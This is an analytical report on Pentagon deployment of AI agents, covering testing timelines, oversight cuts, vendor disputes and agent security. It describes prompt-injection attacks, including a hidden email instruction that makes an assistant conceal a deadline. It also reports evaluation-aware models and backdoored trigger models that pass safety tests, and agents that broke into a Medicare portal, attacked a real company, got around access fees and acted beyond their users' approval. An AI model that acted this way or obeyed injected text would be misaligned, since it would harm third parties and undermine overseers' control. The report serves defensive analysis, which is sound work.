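Defense One also cites a technical objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. Sikka argued in July 2025 that a language model does a limited amount of computing for each piece of text it produces, so it must make things up when a task needs more. An agent can avoid part of this limit by passing calculations to ordinary software, and models have improved greatly since Sikka made the argument. But a commander who receives an option within seconds will still have little time to check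 where it came from.

### Agents that defend Army networks

Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for cyber work. By October the task force had mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team of agents, with roles such as network analyst. Lawrence reports that the agents train in a sandbox, after which the task force has let them work on the Army's part of the Department of Defense Information Network. That network has unclassified and classified parts, and the command has not said publicly which the agents may enter.

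Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, treats each agent like a new human operator who is "only allowed to do so much". People check an agent's work and retrain it before it moves to the next task. Eubank said that no agent had yet strayed and that the command plans to loosen the guardrails gradually. This approach is close to what the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, and almost the reverse of GenAI.mil, where any user can share a new agent immediately. But Lexington began with about a dozen people and a handful of roles, and no organization could supervise half a million agents this closely.

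Project Griffin, an Army pilot, would give agents more freedom to act. They would read data from sensors across the Army's networks and automatically carry out defensive actions through security tools such as Microsoft Defender. The Army has not said publicly whether those networks include classified ones. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies in August 2026 about "a bunch of agents roaming around" that were themselves vulnerable. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026).

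Sok's warning applies especially to agents that defend networks, because attackers write some of what those agents read. A hacker can put a prompt injection in the name of a malicious file or the text of a phishing email. An agent that reads it while investigating the attack may then ignore the hacker or cut off a legitimate user.

The Army asked for safeguards beyond a code scan. The system must keep a complete audit trail of every action and treat the network as already compromised. Administrators must be able to set how confident an agent must be before taking different kinds of action. They must also have an undo function and a "master kill switch" that stops pending high-level actions within seconds.

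Officials want these agents because human analysts cannot keep up with the volume of sensor data or with attackers who use AI. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the Army would be at a disadvantage if it did not use AI too. Over 100 companies offered to build the system, and the Army planned to announce two winners on October 16, 2026. The winners will have to show that the controls work on a live network.

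## Thirty days from release to deployment: testing frontier models for defense networks

An AI agent can behave differently when its operators replace its language model, even if they change nothing else. AI companies release new models every few months, so the Pentagon has to decide how much testing each one needs. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth told the CDAO to set up a schedule with vendors that lets the Pentagon deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. He made this a primary criterion for buying models, so a company that needs longer could lose contracts. He wrote in the Department of War memo that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old".

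Read strictly, the rule requires the Pentagon to be able to deploy a model within 30 days of its release. It does not require officials to approve every model in that time, and an authorizing official who finds a serious flaw can still refuse an ATO. But Hegseth also listed testing among the "blockers" to eliminate, so an official who takes three months will have to defend the delay to superiors who measure speed.

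Starting the 30-day clock at public release makes some sense, because an adversary can begin using the model that day. It also leaves room for more testing, since a vendor could give government testers a copy weeks earlier, but Hegseth did not ask for early copies in the unclassified memo.

### What fits in a month

When Hegseth set the 30-day target, the services routinely took three to six months or longer to authorize software on their networks, according to Courtney (2026) in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. The Army requires a separate assessment for each setting, so approval for an office network does not cover a device in the field. Each service's testers also decide for themselves what counts as enough evidence. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine failures, the Navy does not have to read the results before testing the same model on ship turbines.

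Common standards would therefore save time without removing a check, and Congress has ordered some. According to Courtney, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for AI that covers prompt injection and data leakage. It also required a team to develop standard tests for AI models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties because they are statutory.

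How much testing fits in 30 days depends mostly on what the testers have built beforehand. The judgements in the table are rough because the Pentagon has not published a test schedule.

| Question about the new model | How to test it | Does it fit in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it fail at tasks the old model could do? | Run the same tasks on both | Yes, if the tasks are ready |
| Does it obey instructions hidden in documents? | Repeat known attacks and invent new ones | Known attacks, yes; new ones, partly |
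| Can a user extract another user's records through it? | Log in with different permissions on a copy of the network | Yes, if the copy exists |
| Does it behave differently outside tests? | Compare realistic trials with records of actual use | Only partly |
| Do staff trust it too much or too little? | Watch units work with it | No, beyond first impressions |

Automated tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate, with some level of confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 such trials, they can rule out a rate above one in 1,000. But users of GenAI.mil's agents were running about 180,000 sessions a week in April, so one failure per 1,000 sessions would mean 180 a week.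 Ruling out more than one a week would take 540,000 trials without a failure, or 18,000 a day for a month. Computers could run that many short trials if software could also judge the results.

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real work. Military work is hard to imitate, and a simple score misses much of what matters. CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* recommends that testers measure whether a model is too aggressive, whether it can detect deception, and whether it changes its confidence in an assessment when new information arrives.

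Delaying an update also loses less than delaying a first deployment, because the military can keep using the old model in the meantime. If the old model is worth 1 unit a month and the new one 1.2, a three-month delay loses 0.6 units, compared with 3.6 if there were no old model. The 30-day rule is easier to defend where new models are much better than old ones or fix a known weakness. Cyber defense may be such a case, since attackers can use a new public model immediately.

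### Models that notice the test

Testers also have to assume that a model behaves the same way whether or not it detects a test. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper, gives reasons to doubt this. It surveys existing alignment research and considers the implications for national security, but includes no new experiments.

Misalignment, where a system pursues the wrong objective, differs from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable targeting system makes scattered mistakes, which better engineering reduces. A system that has learned to look for the wrong things may become better at finding them as it improves. The error can also stay hidden during testing. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right, and it ignored the coin when the researchers moved it.

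More capable models can also be harder to test because they recognize that they are being tested. On some tests for misaligned behaviour, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80% of the time that it might be in an evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. In another study, researchers trained models to act harmfully only when they saw a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

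The survey's evidence comes mainly from 2025 models, which newer ones have since replaced. CNAS also acknowledges that researchers had seen worse behaviour in experiments than in real use, and that some later releases were both more capable and better behaved. The findings don't show that a current model would act against a brigade using it, but they do mean that a month of testing without failures is weaker evidence than the 3/n formula suggests, however many trials it includes.

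Developers usually train models to be helpful, but under need-to-know rules a military model must often withhold information from users who lack the right clearance. A longer test would help measure how reliably a model does this. It would be safer still for the network to block files the user is not cleared to see, so that secrecy does not depend on the model's judgement.

Two of the paper's recommendations could make 30 days more workable. One is to build realistic copies of national security systems for testing, much as the military already does for cyber training. Building them would take far longer than a month, but testers could then use them for every new model. The other is to test the controls as if the model were working against its operators. People play the model, with the same access to email or code, and look for ways to do harm undetected. Much of this work would carry over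 to the next model because it tests the network's defenses. Testers would still have to check whether the new model could do things that the human attackers could not.

The authors support rapid adoption and expect the advantage to go to whoever can field systems that work as intended. They also help explain what Hegseth meant by accepting "imperfect alignment". The CDAO's own glossary defines alignment as a measure of whether AI models reflect human preferences or values, which makes it more likely that he meant the phrase in its technical sense.

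### The test office after the cuts

Hegseth shrank the Pentagon's main independent test office seven months before he set the 30-day target. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that failed in tests or in combat. It oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions, and its director reports to both the secretary and Congress.

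In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that got in the way of deploying the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Military Times (2025) put the previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the Government Accountability Office's higher count of 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year.

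The office now oversees fewer programs with much less staff. Its list fell from 265 programs to 173, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Senator Warren's office, 2026). By the auditors' figures, the office went from one civilian for every 2.5 programs to one for almost six, even if all 30 posts are filled. These counts include administrative staff, so the number of programs per assessor is higher.

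GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know, and that the military might now receive weapons with undocumented flaws. Stopping a support contract had also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E maintained that it had continued to ensure adequate testing and provide rigorous, independent evaluations.

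Former senior defense officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* said the cuts could speed up fielding but risked the loss of independent oversight. Rapid-acquisition programs already receive little of that oversight. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that only 15 of about 110 such programs were on the office's list. The office's staff worried that the services might choose the rapid route partly to avoid some tests.

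Congress later told Hegseth to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, and by June 2026 the office was analyzing its workload. But *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them. Outsiders now find it harder to judge whether the smaller office is catching fewer flaws.

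The cuts affect commercial AI models mostly indirectly, since DOT&E oversees weapons programs and does not approve each new chatbot. But it wrote the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems. As Courtney explains, the manual requires government testers to use data the contractor did not train on, because a model can score well on examples it has already seen. That rule is still in place after the cuts, but preparing fresh data for every model takes people with time and expertise.

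### From one vendor to eight

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorized for its highest-classification networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry complain that the Pentagon did not add matching staff, legal capacity or test infrastructure.

The expansion gives the military alternatives if a model falls behind or a supplier withdraws. It may also improve safety. CNAS recommends buying from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's work and a single hidden flaw does not affect every system. For example, one vendor's agent could search the brigade's supply estimate for leaks that the other vendor's agent missed.

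But every vendor adds releases to test. If each of the eight released one major model every three months, the Pentagon would have 32 to consider each year. With 30 days for each, testers would be working on two or three at a time. They could cope by testing only the models someone plans to use, or by using the same tests for every vendor. Otherwise they would have less time for each model just as the models moved onto Secret and Top Secret networks.

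### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was the only vendor before May, and by then the Pentagon was removing its products. Their dispute began over who may limit a model's use. In January, Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion, Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses, and it refused. In early March he declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and the chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

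The Pentagon maintains that the military must be able to use its software for every lawful purpose without a company's permission. Its concern about dependence is reasonable, since commanders need to know before an operation what their tools will do. Anthropic holds that it may decline to supply its models for two uses. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its warning that the government's approach exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Neither of Anthropic's limits concerned who may read classified files, so the dispute removed a restriction on how the military may use a model but left the rules on need to know and accreditation unchanged.

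A vendor that wants to delay a release for safety reasons now deals with a customer that values speed and has shown that it will exclude a company over contract terms. This could affect security testing by making some vendors slower to admit that a model is not ready, though there is no public evidence that this has happened.

The courts have disagreed about the government's response. In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the supply chain designation while the case continued. The court saw only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk, and did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic in a separate case, calling the government's actions "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. The judge accepted that the Pentagon could choose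 its own suppliers but found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic.

On September 25, the Washington court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a different law. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, reports that seventeen former officials supported the request and argued that the designation was a pretext. In late November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote that a rehearing was likely. By early December there was no public sign of a decision, so the ruling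 for the Pentagon stands.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research under secretary, said on September 10 that about 90% of its classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. He said that users of Maven, whose work had moved months earlier, preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. These comparisons do not show which model is better at protecting secrets or resisting prompt injection.

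The move also gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a model. When the 180 days ran out in early September, about a tenth of the classified work still had to be moved. Changing vendors is harder than installing a new version from the same vendor, so the 30-day target might still be achievable for updates, but it looks optimistic for a new supplier on a classified network.

### ChatGPT's seven-month wait

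ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil is the best evidence that security checks survived Hegseth's order. The plan to add it was public by February 9, 2026, but staff could not use it there until August 31, nearly seven months later. According to Tucker, months of security testing came first. The Pentagon wanted the product and had a rule favoring new models, but it did not deploy ChatGPT on the network within 30 days of announcing the plan.

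This is one case, and it concerned unclassified work. Contract talks or technical integration may explain some of the wait, and the Pentagon has not published the test results. ChatGPT was also its vendor's first product on the platform. Later versions may go through a much shorter review, and the 30-day rule will matter most for those.

Some limits on what the models can reach also seem to have stayed in place. An unnamed official told Vincent in September that GenAI.mil had no interface that let other software use its models and could not work inside an email inbox. The official also complained of being unable to build agents there. Since staff had already built hundreds of thousands of agents, the official presumably meant ones that can act across several systems, as commercial agents do.

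Keeping an agent out of the inbox prevents some of the attacks that security agencies worry about, but it also limits how much time the agent can save. The official, who pays for Claude at home, estimated that it takes 20 minutes there to do work that takes four hours on government systems. That is one person's impression, and an agent is much easier to deploy at home, where there are no military secrets. But if even a small part of the difference is real across three million people, the Pentagon loses a great deal of working time to its restrictions.

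Supporters of faster adoption can therefore reply that testing does hold the military back. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which uses autonomous drones as its main example, lists testing requirements among eight bottlenecks to adoption. The others include technical problems, culture and politics, so shorter tests alone would leave most of the bottlenecks in place.

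### What the Iran campaign supports

The war with Iran gave supporters of fast AI adoption their most impressive example. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Operations moved more than twice as fast as in the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Commanders who can plan that quickly may destroy missile launchers before an enemy can move or fire them, which could save many lives on their own side.

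The example supports having capable AI in place before a war starts. It supports the 30-day rule less strongly, because the advantage came from a model inside Maven, which had taken years to develop. Nobody has shown that a newer model with less testing would have done better. Anthropic also had contractual limits on Claude in place, and forces kept using Claude after Hegseth had ordered its removal. Anthropic's supporters can argue that the limits evidently did not cripple the campaign. The Pentagon can answer that no military should depend in wartime on a company it is in a dispute with.

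The military told Fox News that people made the final decisions. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, too fast for a single officer to check properly, but twenty officers working around the clock would have had almost half an hour for each target. The Pentagon has not disclosed how many people reviewed the targets or what they could see besides the model's recommendation, and how much of a check they provided depends on both.

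Kane and Chaudhry also favor fast adoption, but they object that the Pentagon has not built the means to evaluate what it deploys. A single test of older military AI could remain valid for years because each system did one task and stayed the same, whereas today's models do many tasks and change constantly. Operators may also trust a model too much because its answers are well written and give precise coordinates.

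On HalluLens, a 2025 test, leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Newer models are better, so these figures are not a good guide to the models the Pentagon uses now. The wide range matters more, because a model that is reliable at one task can be poor at another, so testers have to examine each use.

Kane and Chaudhry also think a rushed evaluation can slow adoption. If nobody has worked out how a model fails, soldiers will discover its failures themselves, stop trusting it and go back to their old methods. Saving a month before deployment could then delay adoption by many more. They make a similar criticism of NSPM-11, in which Trump called for reliable and controllable AI without naming an office to ensure it or providing money for the work.

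The Pentagon could have answered some of these doubts with the first demonstrations of its seven priority projects, but it missed the July 2026 deadline for them. By then, GenAI.mil, one of the seven, already had more than a million users, and the department had launched Agent Network in June. But launches and user counts do not show that a system works well under realistic conditions. The demonstrations were supposed to provide that evidence, and without them outsiders cannot tell whether the newer tools units receive through faster deployment are better than the old ones.

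## What has happened when AI agents had broad access

The Pentagon has published very little about how its agents behave when they can read large amounts of data, so the best evidence comes from civilian tests and accidents. Manning and Snowden also had too much access, and they did harm because they decided to break the rules. An agent with the same access can leak a file even if no one inside the organisation decides to leak it. It may follow an instruction that an outsider hid in a document (prompt injection), or bypass a restriction that blocks its task. A clearance investigation looks for debts, grievances and foreign ties, which wouldn't predict either failure.

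Anyone can practise attacks on a commercial AI model for weeks, and many of the Pentagon's agents run on versions of models that the public can buy. Officers fall for forged emails too, but an attacker cannot practise on a copy of a particular officer, and a failed attempt may put the officer on guard.

### How often prompt injection works

In the competition behind *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to violate set policies. More than 62,000 attempts worked, or about 3.4%, but that average understates how vulnerable the models were. With a single query, the models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and with ten queries most models did so on close to 100%. Attackers had more success when they hid instructions in outside material than when they addressed the agent directly. The attacks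 were particularly effective at extracting confidential information, the failure that matters most for need-to-know rules.

A later competition tested whether an attack could also escape the user's notice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A hidden instruction makes the assistant mark a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary, which otherwise looks normal.

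The attackers succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The concealment weakens the brigade logistics officer's main safeguard, which is reading the finished supply estimate.

Attack success rates also differ greatly between tasks. Attackers made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios. They had a 0.5% success rate and succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and every scenario had been equally risky, they would have succeeded at least once in about 30. Some jobs are evidently much safer to give an agent than others, so a single attack success rate for a model is a poor guide to whether it should have access to a particular set of files.

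Buying from several vendors may protect the Pentagon less than it hopes. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attackers also succeeded with nearly identical text in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A second vendor's agent could still catch some of the first agent's mistakes, but the same hidden instruction might work against both.

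Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks that get one turn with the agent, not as estimates of how often real attacks succeed. The competitors could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, whereas a hostile supplier would have to guess much of that. They did not test attackers who adapt to the agent's replies over several turns. They also switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models, though one model seemed slightly more resistant with reasoning on.

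How well the newest models resist attacks is less clear. The 0.5% and 8.5% rates are for models from 2025, and some of their successors have improved a lot. When the researchers reran a collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Across the 13 models, however, the link between ability and resistance was weak and not statistically significant, and the developer's training methods seemed to matter more.

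*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, tested 19 models, ranging from old ones such as Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.4. On average, attacks compromised the agent in 19.6% of runs according to an AI judge, or 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. Because the average includes old models, it probably overstates the risk from the best current ones. The earlier competition used different tasks and attacks, so comparing the two results cannot show a trend.

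Developers do not seem to regard the problem as solved. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, the security company that ran the second competition, held new rounds of it through August 2026. Reflection, which makes the Beam model, is also sponsoring a three-week contest with other leading AI companies, offering large prizes for prompt injections that work on finished agent products.

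### What the cyber agencies advise

In guidance released on May 1, CISA (2026) and its allied partners said organisations should never give an AI agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. According to TechInformed, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, said the guidance focuses on critical infrastructure and the defense sector. So although the guidance does not bind military commands, they cannot easily dismiss it as advice for civilians.

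The rule is based on least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend credentials that expire when the job ends. If one step requires extra access, the agent should lose it when that step ends. The agent should not be able to change its own permissions, or hand them to another agent without a record and an expiry date. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that makes that decision can exempt itself.

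Under this approach, the brigade's supply agent might get a credential that covers one brigade's stock records and lasts an afternoon. The agencies' example of the usual alternative is a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking. Its owner may never notice the extra access, because the assistant schedules meetings equally well either way.

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a further warning in response to a small incident. An agent achieved what its user wanted by removing another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved, and it could not reverse the change, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*. The directorate repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks and told individuals to review and approve agents' actions.

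If the Pentagon followed this advice strictly, it could not run Agent Network and would have to withdraw many of its other agents from sensitive work. The agencies do not estimate how much that would weaken a military in a war. They argue organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security methods improve. Supporters of the competition argument would reject this as too slow.

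### The Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending during the company's internal training and evaluation. It had internet access but lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

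Nobody had given the agent permission to read the non-public files, and there is no sign that an attacker tricked it. It had a legitimate task and exploited a flaw in the website to get more data. Most human researchers would not have exploited the flaw, if only because breaking into a government computer is a crime. The case shows a weakness in relying on permissions alone, because an agent that can find software flaws may be able to read more than its administrator allowed.

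OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of past runs. The company did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, until September 10, 83 days after the breach. It sent the warning to an email address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the message about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on September 15.

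The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of program files and settings and had created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to personal information, but called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised the late notice. Investigations were still under way at the time. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the unauthorised access to Australian government websites and for the company's response.

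OpenAI found the breach by reviewing past runs, so it must have kept some record of what the agent did, but nobody acted on that record for weeks. An agent on a military network could likewise leak files for months, even with a perfect log, if nothing checked the log while the agent was working.

### Anthropic's models on real websites

In October, Anthropic reported four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the US.

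In some of these tests, Anthropic deliberately allowed internet access to grade Claude on realistic tasks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that one model queried a state agency's database without paying and another sent an invented tip to a police department. A transcript review that began in July uncovered most of the cases. Anthropic did not name the police department, but the Philadelphia police disclosed their involvement in a press release on the day of the report.

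Anthropic's models sometimes got around restrictions on government websites. The company considers the real-world impact minimal. As Rijo points out, it did not publish the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs with such behaviour, so readers cannot tell how often this happened.

Anthropic had disclosed more serious cases in July and September. It had told models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left them online, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, had instructions to attack a fictional company. When it could not find its target, it attacked a real company with the same name, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports. According to Fortune (2026), the model extracted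 login credentials, reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's production data, and continued despite apparent evidence that the system was real.

In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Anthropic traced the incidents to the models' tendency to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and to their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

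These models had instructions to attack something, and they ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products. Neither is true of an agent that estimates fuel, so judging it by the July cases would exaggerate its danger. The cases are more relevant to the claim that an agent is safe because its network is closed, since the people running these tests also believed that the models had no way out.

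### An assistant that could read its user's files

The case closest to the brigade's supply agent is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can search its user's emails, documents and chats. In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could have used a single email to make Copilot send out information from those sources, without the user clicking on anything. Aim Security had reported the flaw, which it called EchoLeak, to Microsoft in January, and Microsoft fixed it before the disclosure. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

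Copilot's user was allowed to open every file at risk, so a check of the user's permissions would have approved each request. The danger came from combining private files, text from a stranger and a way to send information out. An administrator could have reduced it by removing any one of the three, for example by keeping outside email away from Copilot.

On a Secret network, an agent that uses an officer's login would have the same weakness, and loose permissions would make it worse.

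### Where an agent is easier to control

Supporters of wider access can point out that cleared people are hard to control too. An officer remembers what he has read, can describe it to a friend and may hold a grievance for years before anyone notices. An administrator can record everything an AI agent does, give it access for a single task and shut it down in seconds. These are real advantages, but someone has to build each control first.

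| Advantage | With a cleared person | With an agent | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | The network can log files opened, but not what the person remembers or says | The network can log every file, query and action | A log that the agent cannot alter, naming the agent, its user and each file |
| Access for one task | The person keeps the knowledge afterwards | The credential expires and the agent keeps nothing | A permission check at every request, and deletion of the agent's stored memory |
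| Immediate cutoff | The person may still have copies and can talk | Software can stop the agent in the middle of a task | Live monitoring, and a switch that also stops any other agents it started |
| Testing in advance | Investigators check records and hold interviews | Testers can run thousands of trials | A realistic copy of the network and skilled attackers |

Anthropic has built a monitor that comes close to the third row. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how it looks for models that probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Few offices could intervene that quickly when an analyst starts copying files.

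According to Rijo, Anthropic's new tools blocked all the cases in its October report. That is encouraging, although known cases are easier to block than new ones. Anthropic also kept live internet access off for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tools worked reliably.

Complete logging is also hard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents produce enormous, repetitive logs in which important events are hard to find. An agent's tools may act outside the part of the system that administrators monitor, and when several agents share a task, it can be hard to tell which one caused an error. The agencies want software to detect unusual behaviour as it happens, and a person to approve any request to delete records.

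Even with all the controls in the table, an agent could leak a file before a monitor could react, so it also needs limits on where it can send information, particularly after reading outside material. Dziemian and colleagues similarly recommend designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from steering their actions, because training models to resist attacks has not been enough.

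With these controls in place, the brigade's supply agent could be safer than an officer doing the same job from the same records, because the agent would lose its access and its copies when the task ended, while the officer would still remember the information at the next posting. This mainly supports giving agents narrow access more readily. Agents that scan continuously, like those in Agent Network, would lack much of this advantage because their access would never expire.

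### How much applies to classified networks

A closed network blocks the easiest attacks. A stranger cannot email an agent on a Secret network, and an agent there cannot simply post a file on the public internet. Deployed models also have safeguards that the OpenAI and Anthropic test models lacked. For both reasons, the civilian record probably overstates the chance that a classified agent will leak to an outsider.

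But closed networks take in a lot of outside text. Staff bring in suppliers' files, news reports and software updates. Intelligence databases also contain intercepted messages and captured documents, many of them written by adversaries. If Chinese officers suspected that American AI agents were reading their messages, they could plant instructions in them. They would not see the result, so refining an attack would be much harder for them than it was for the competitors. A cleared insider, however, could test attacks on the network directly.

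An injected instruction could do harm without sending anything outside the network. It might make the supply agent leave out a fuel shortage, or copy a line from a restricted report into an estimate for fifty readers. The civilian tests are most relevant to these failures because the failures depend on how the model treats the text it reads, not on an internet connection.

The incidents apply less directly to classified networks. They show that agents can exceed their instructions and that supposedly isolated systems can be misconfigured. Properly built isolation worked better. Anthropic searched recent evaluations run inside its own sandbox tools and found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden systems, although models had taken advantage of various configuration errors. A classified network with well-tested boundaries should hold up better than the misconfigured July tests, but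 its administrators would have to check the settings more carefully than Anthropic's partner evidently did.

None of this evidence shows how often such failures would happen in military use. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs, and Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts to find four serious incidents, so the worst failures seem to be very rare per run. But in many of those runs the model had no chance to do such harm, and the searches may have missed cases. A classified leak could also do far more harm than a leak of a few hundred rows of company data. The Pentagon could get much better figures by planting harmless decoy files on a copy of a Secret network and counting how often its agents open them or repeat their contents.

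## Which safeguards weaken first

Hegseth has relaxed some safeguards on military AI by written order, and the Army left others out of a prototype. A few have failed in use, but the reported failures involved human users or civilian systems. There is no public report of a Pentagon AI agent leaking data. The table shows which of these outcomes apply to each of eight safeguards. It counts a rule as waived on paper if officials weakened it in writing, even if they did not abolish it.

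| Safeguard | Waived on paper | Missing in a prototype | Shown to have failed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner's refusal | Weakened: owners must justify refusing the CDAO within seven days | No | No public case | Partly: owners can still refuse, and need to know still applies |
| Length of testing | Weakened: a 30-day target for deploying new models | Yes: NGC2 hosted applications the Army had not assessed | No public case | Partly: ChatGPT went through months of tests |
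| Review of each agent | No known waiver | No | No public case | In small programs; on GenAI.mil one authorization seems to cover every agent |
| Access limits inside a platform | No known waiver | Yes: any NGC2 user could open everything | With people, yes (Manning, Snowden, Teixeira); with an agent, only in a civilian system | Unclear: the Army has published no test of its fixes |
| Activity logs | No known waiver | Yes: NGC2 did not log users' actions | Only in a civilian case, where nobody acted on the records for weeks | Unclear: GenAI.mil counts sessions but may not log files |
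| Vendor use limits | Yes: Hegseth ordered contracts to allow "any lawful use" | No | No public case | No: Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work |
| Network separation | No known waiver | No | Only in civilian tests that a mistake left online | Yes |
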